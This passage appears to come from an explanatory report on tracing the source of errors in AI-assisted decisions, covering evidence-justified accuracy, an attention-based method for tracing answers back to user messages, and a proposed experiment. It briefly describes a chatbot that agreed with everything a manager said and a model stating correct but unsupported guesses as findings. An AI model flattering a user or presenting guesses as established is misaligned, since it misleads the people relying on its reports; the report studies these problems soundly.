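Sonnet's 22 correct claims shouldn't count as successes, because nothing in its evidence would have let Sonnet or a reader of its report tell them apart from the 4 wrong ones. Sonnet picked a document that looked likely, and would presumably have picked the same one if the label had referred to something else, so its claim adds nothing to what a reader could have guessed. A finding has to rest on evidence another person can check, especially if the people blamed are going to dispute it.

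This could easily happen at the firm. Suppose the folder holds two versions of the spreadsheet, one with the checkout column and one without, and the chat log records only that the manager attached "sales data". An investigator who assumes the model received the version with the column will blame the model for ignoring it. That may well be right, but if the manager attached the other version, the model never received the column.

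An ordinary accuracy score doesn't show whether the evidence justified an answer. When Yun and colleagues supplied the table, the number of Sonnet's answers that matched the complete record rose only from 46 to 49 out of 64. The number that its evidence justified, including those where it rightly declined to answer, rose from 26 to 49. In 11 cases, both models made the same correct but unsupported claim, so asking a second model for confirmation wouldn't have exposed the guess.

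When given the missing link, Sonnet still gave 15 answers that the evidence didn't justify. A simple program that searched for matching text and looked up the labels made no errors, with or without the table, and declined to answer whenever the link was missing. A program like this is therefore a better choice for questions such as whether a figure in the memo appears in a certain version of the spreadsheet.

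### Tracing a sentence back to the user

None of the methods so far can follow a sentence from a model's answer back to something the user said. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, built one that can. It uses a model's attention weights, the numbers that govern how strongly the model draws on each earlier piece of text as it writes. Starting from a chosen passage, it works backwards:

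1. Score every earlier message by how much the passage draws on it, and keep up to three of the highest-scoring ones.
2. If one of these is another of the assistant's messages, repeat the process from there.
3. If it is the output of a tool, such as a database search, go to the message that requested the search and continue from that.
4. If it is a message from the user or a standing instruction, stop, because the trail has reached something that came from outside the model.

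In one of their examples, an airline's assistant tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. Tracing that claim back one step leads to the previous message, which confirms the cancellation and doesn't mention insurance. Repeating the process leads to an earlier message in which the assistant worked out that the customer was eligible, based on the customer's health reason for cancelling and a booking record. The assistant had found that record using the ID the customer gave at the start.

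Tang and colleagues tested the method on 685 conversations. Across four small open models, looking back once found 11% to 38% of the original sources, and repeating the process found 82% to 94%. These figures leave out the irrelevant sources the method added. On a stricter measure that also penalises wrong links between messages, the two models reported in most detail scored between 40% and 63% on the longer conversations, using the better ways of computing the scores.

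The attention weights can come from a different model than the one that wrote the answers, so an investigator could use the method on a saved chat from a commercial assistant. If the firm selected the memo's sentence about prices, the method might well trace it back through the model's first answer to the question "The price rise did it, right?"

That trail wouldn't prove that the manager's question caused the sentence. A passage can draw heavily on a message even if it would have come out the same without it, so the firm would need a replay test to find out. The answer key has a similar limit, since other language models produced it and people checked only a sample and the hardest disagreements. Tang and colleagues say their scores measure agreement with this key, not with what happened inside the model.

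The method is also poorly suited to the kind of error this firm made, because it starts from a passage in the answer, and the missing checkout column isn't in the answer. It also stops at the user's messages, so even if it traced the error to the manager's second question, it would miss the model's part in prompting that question.

### Real users and human investigators

Other methods have the opposite limitation. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from telecommunications engineering in which real user complaints help to locate an agent's mistakes. Its method takes a complaint, such as a correction to a wrong value, and looks for the cause among the agent's earlier steps. It never searches the user's messages, so it can't conclude that the user introduced the error. This suits a company that wants to repair its agent. But the manager had no complaint, because the model had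 agreed with everything, so the method would have to start from a later sign that the decision had failed.

None of these studies tests whether an investigator can tell a user's error from a model's, or measures how often human investigators find a source that is known for certain. The experts' labels for the logs were treated as the correct answers, so the labelling shows how long the task takes and how often experts disagree, but not how often they are right.

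A suitable experiment seems feasible. Researchers could give half of the participants a false hunch about some sales figures, then randomly assign each participant to a neutral or an agreeable chatbot. The error rates in the four groups would show how much the hunch and the chatbot's agreeableness each contributed, as in the table of invented risks for the firm. Investigators who did not know the group assignments could then read the logs and say what had gone wrong. Showing only some of them what each participant had believed before the chat would test whether those beliefs are worth recording.

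Until somebody runs such a test, the firm can't use the accuracy figures for teams of agents to estimate how likely its own investigation is to succeed. A chat of three or four exchanges is far easier to search than a log of a hundred steps, and an investigator who picked a message at random would often pick the right one. But agents' logs can contain everything that passed between them, while much of what influenced the manager was never written down.

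The results about the records probably carry over better, because they concern what a reader can work out from a document, whoever wrote it. They give the firm a good reason to keep the manager's theory about what went wrong on a separate page from the evidence.
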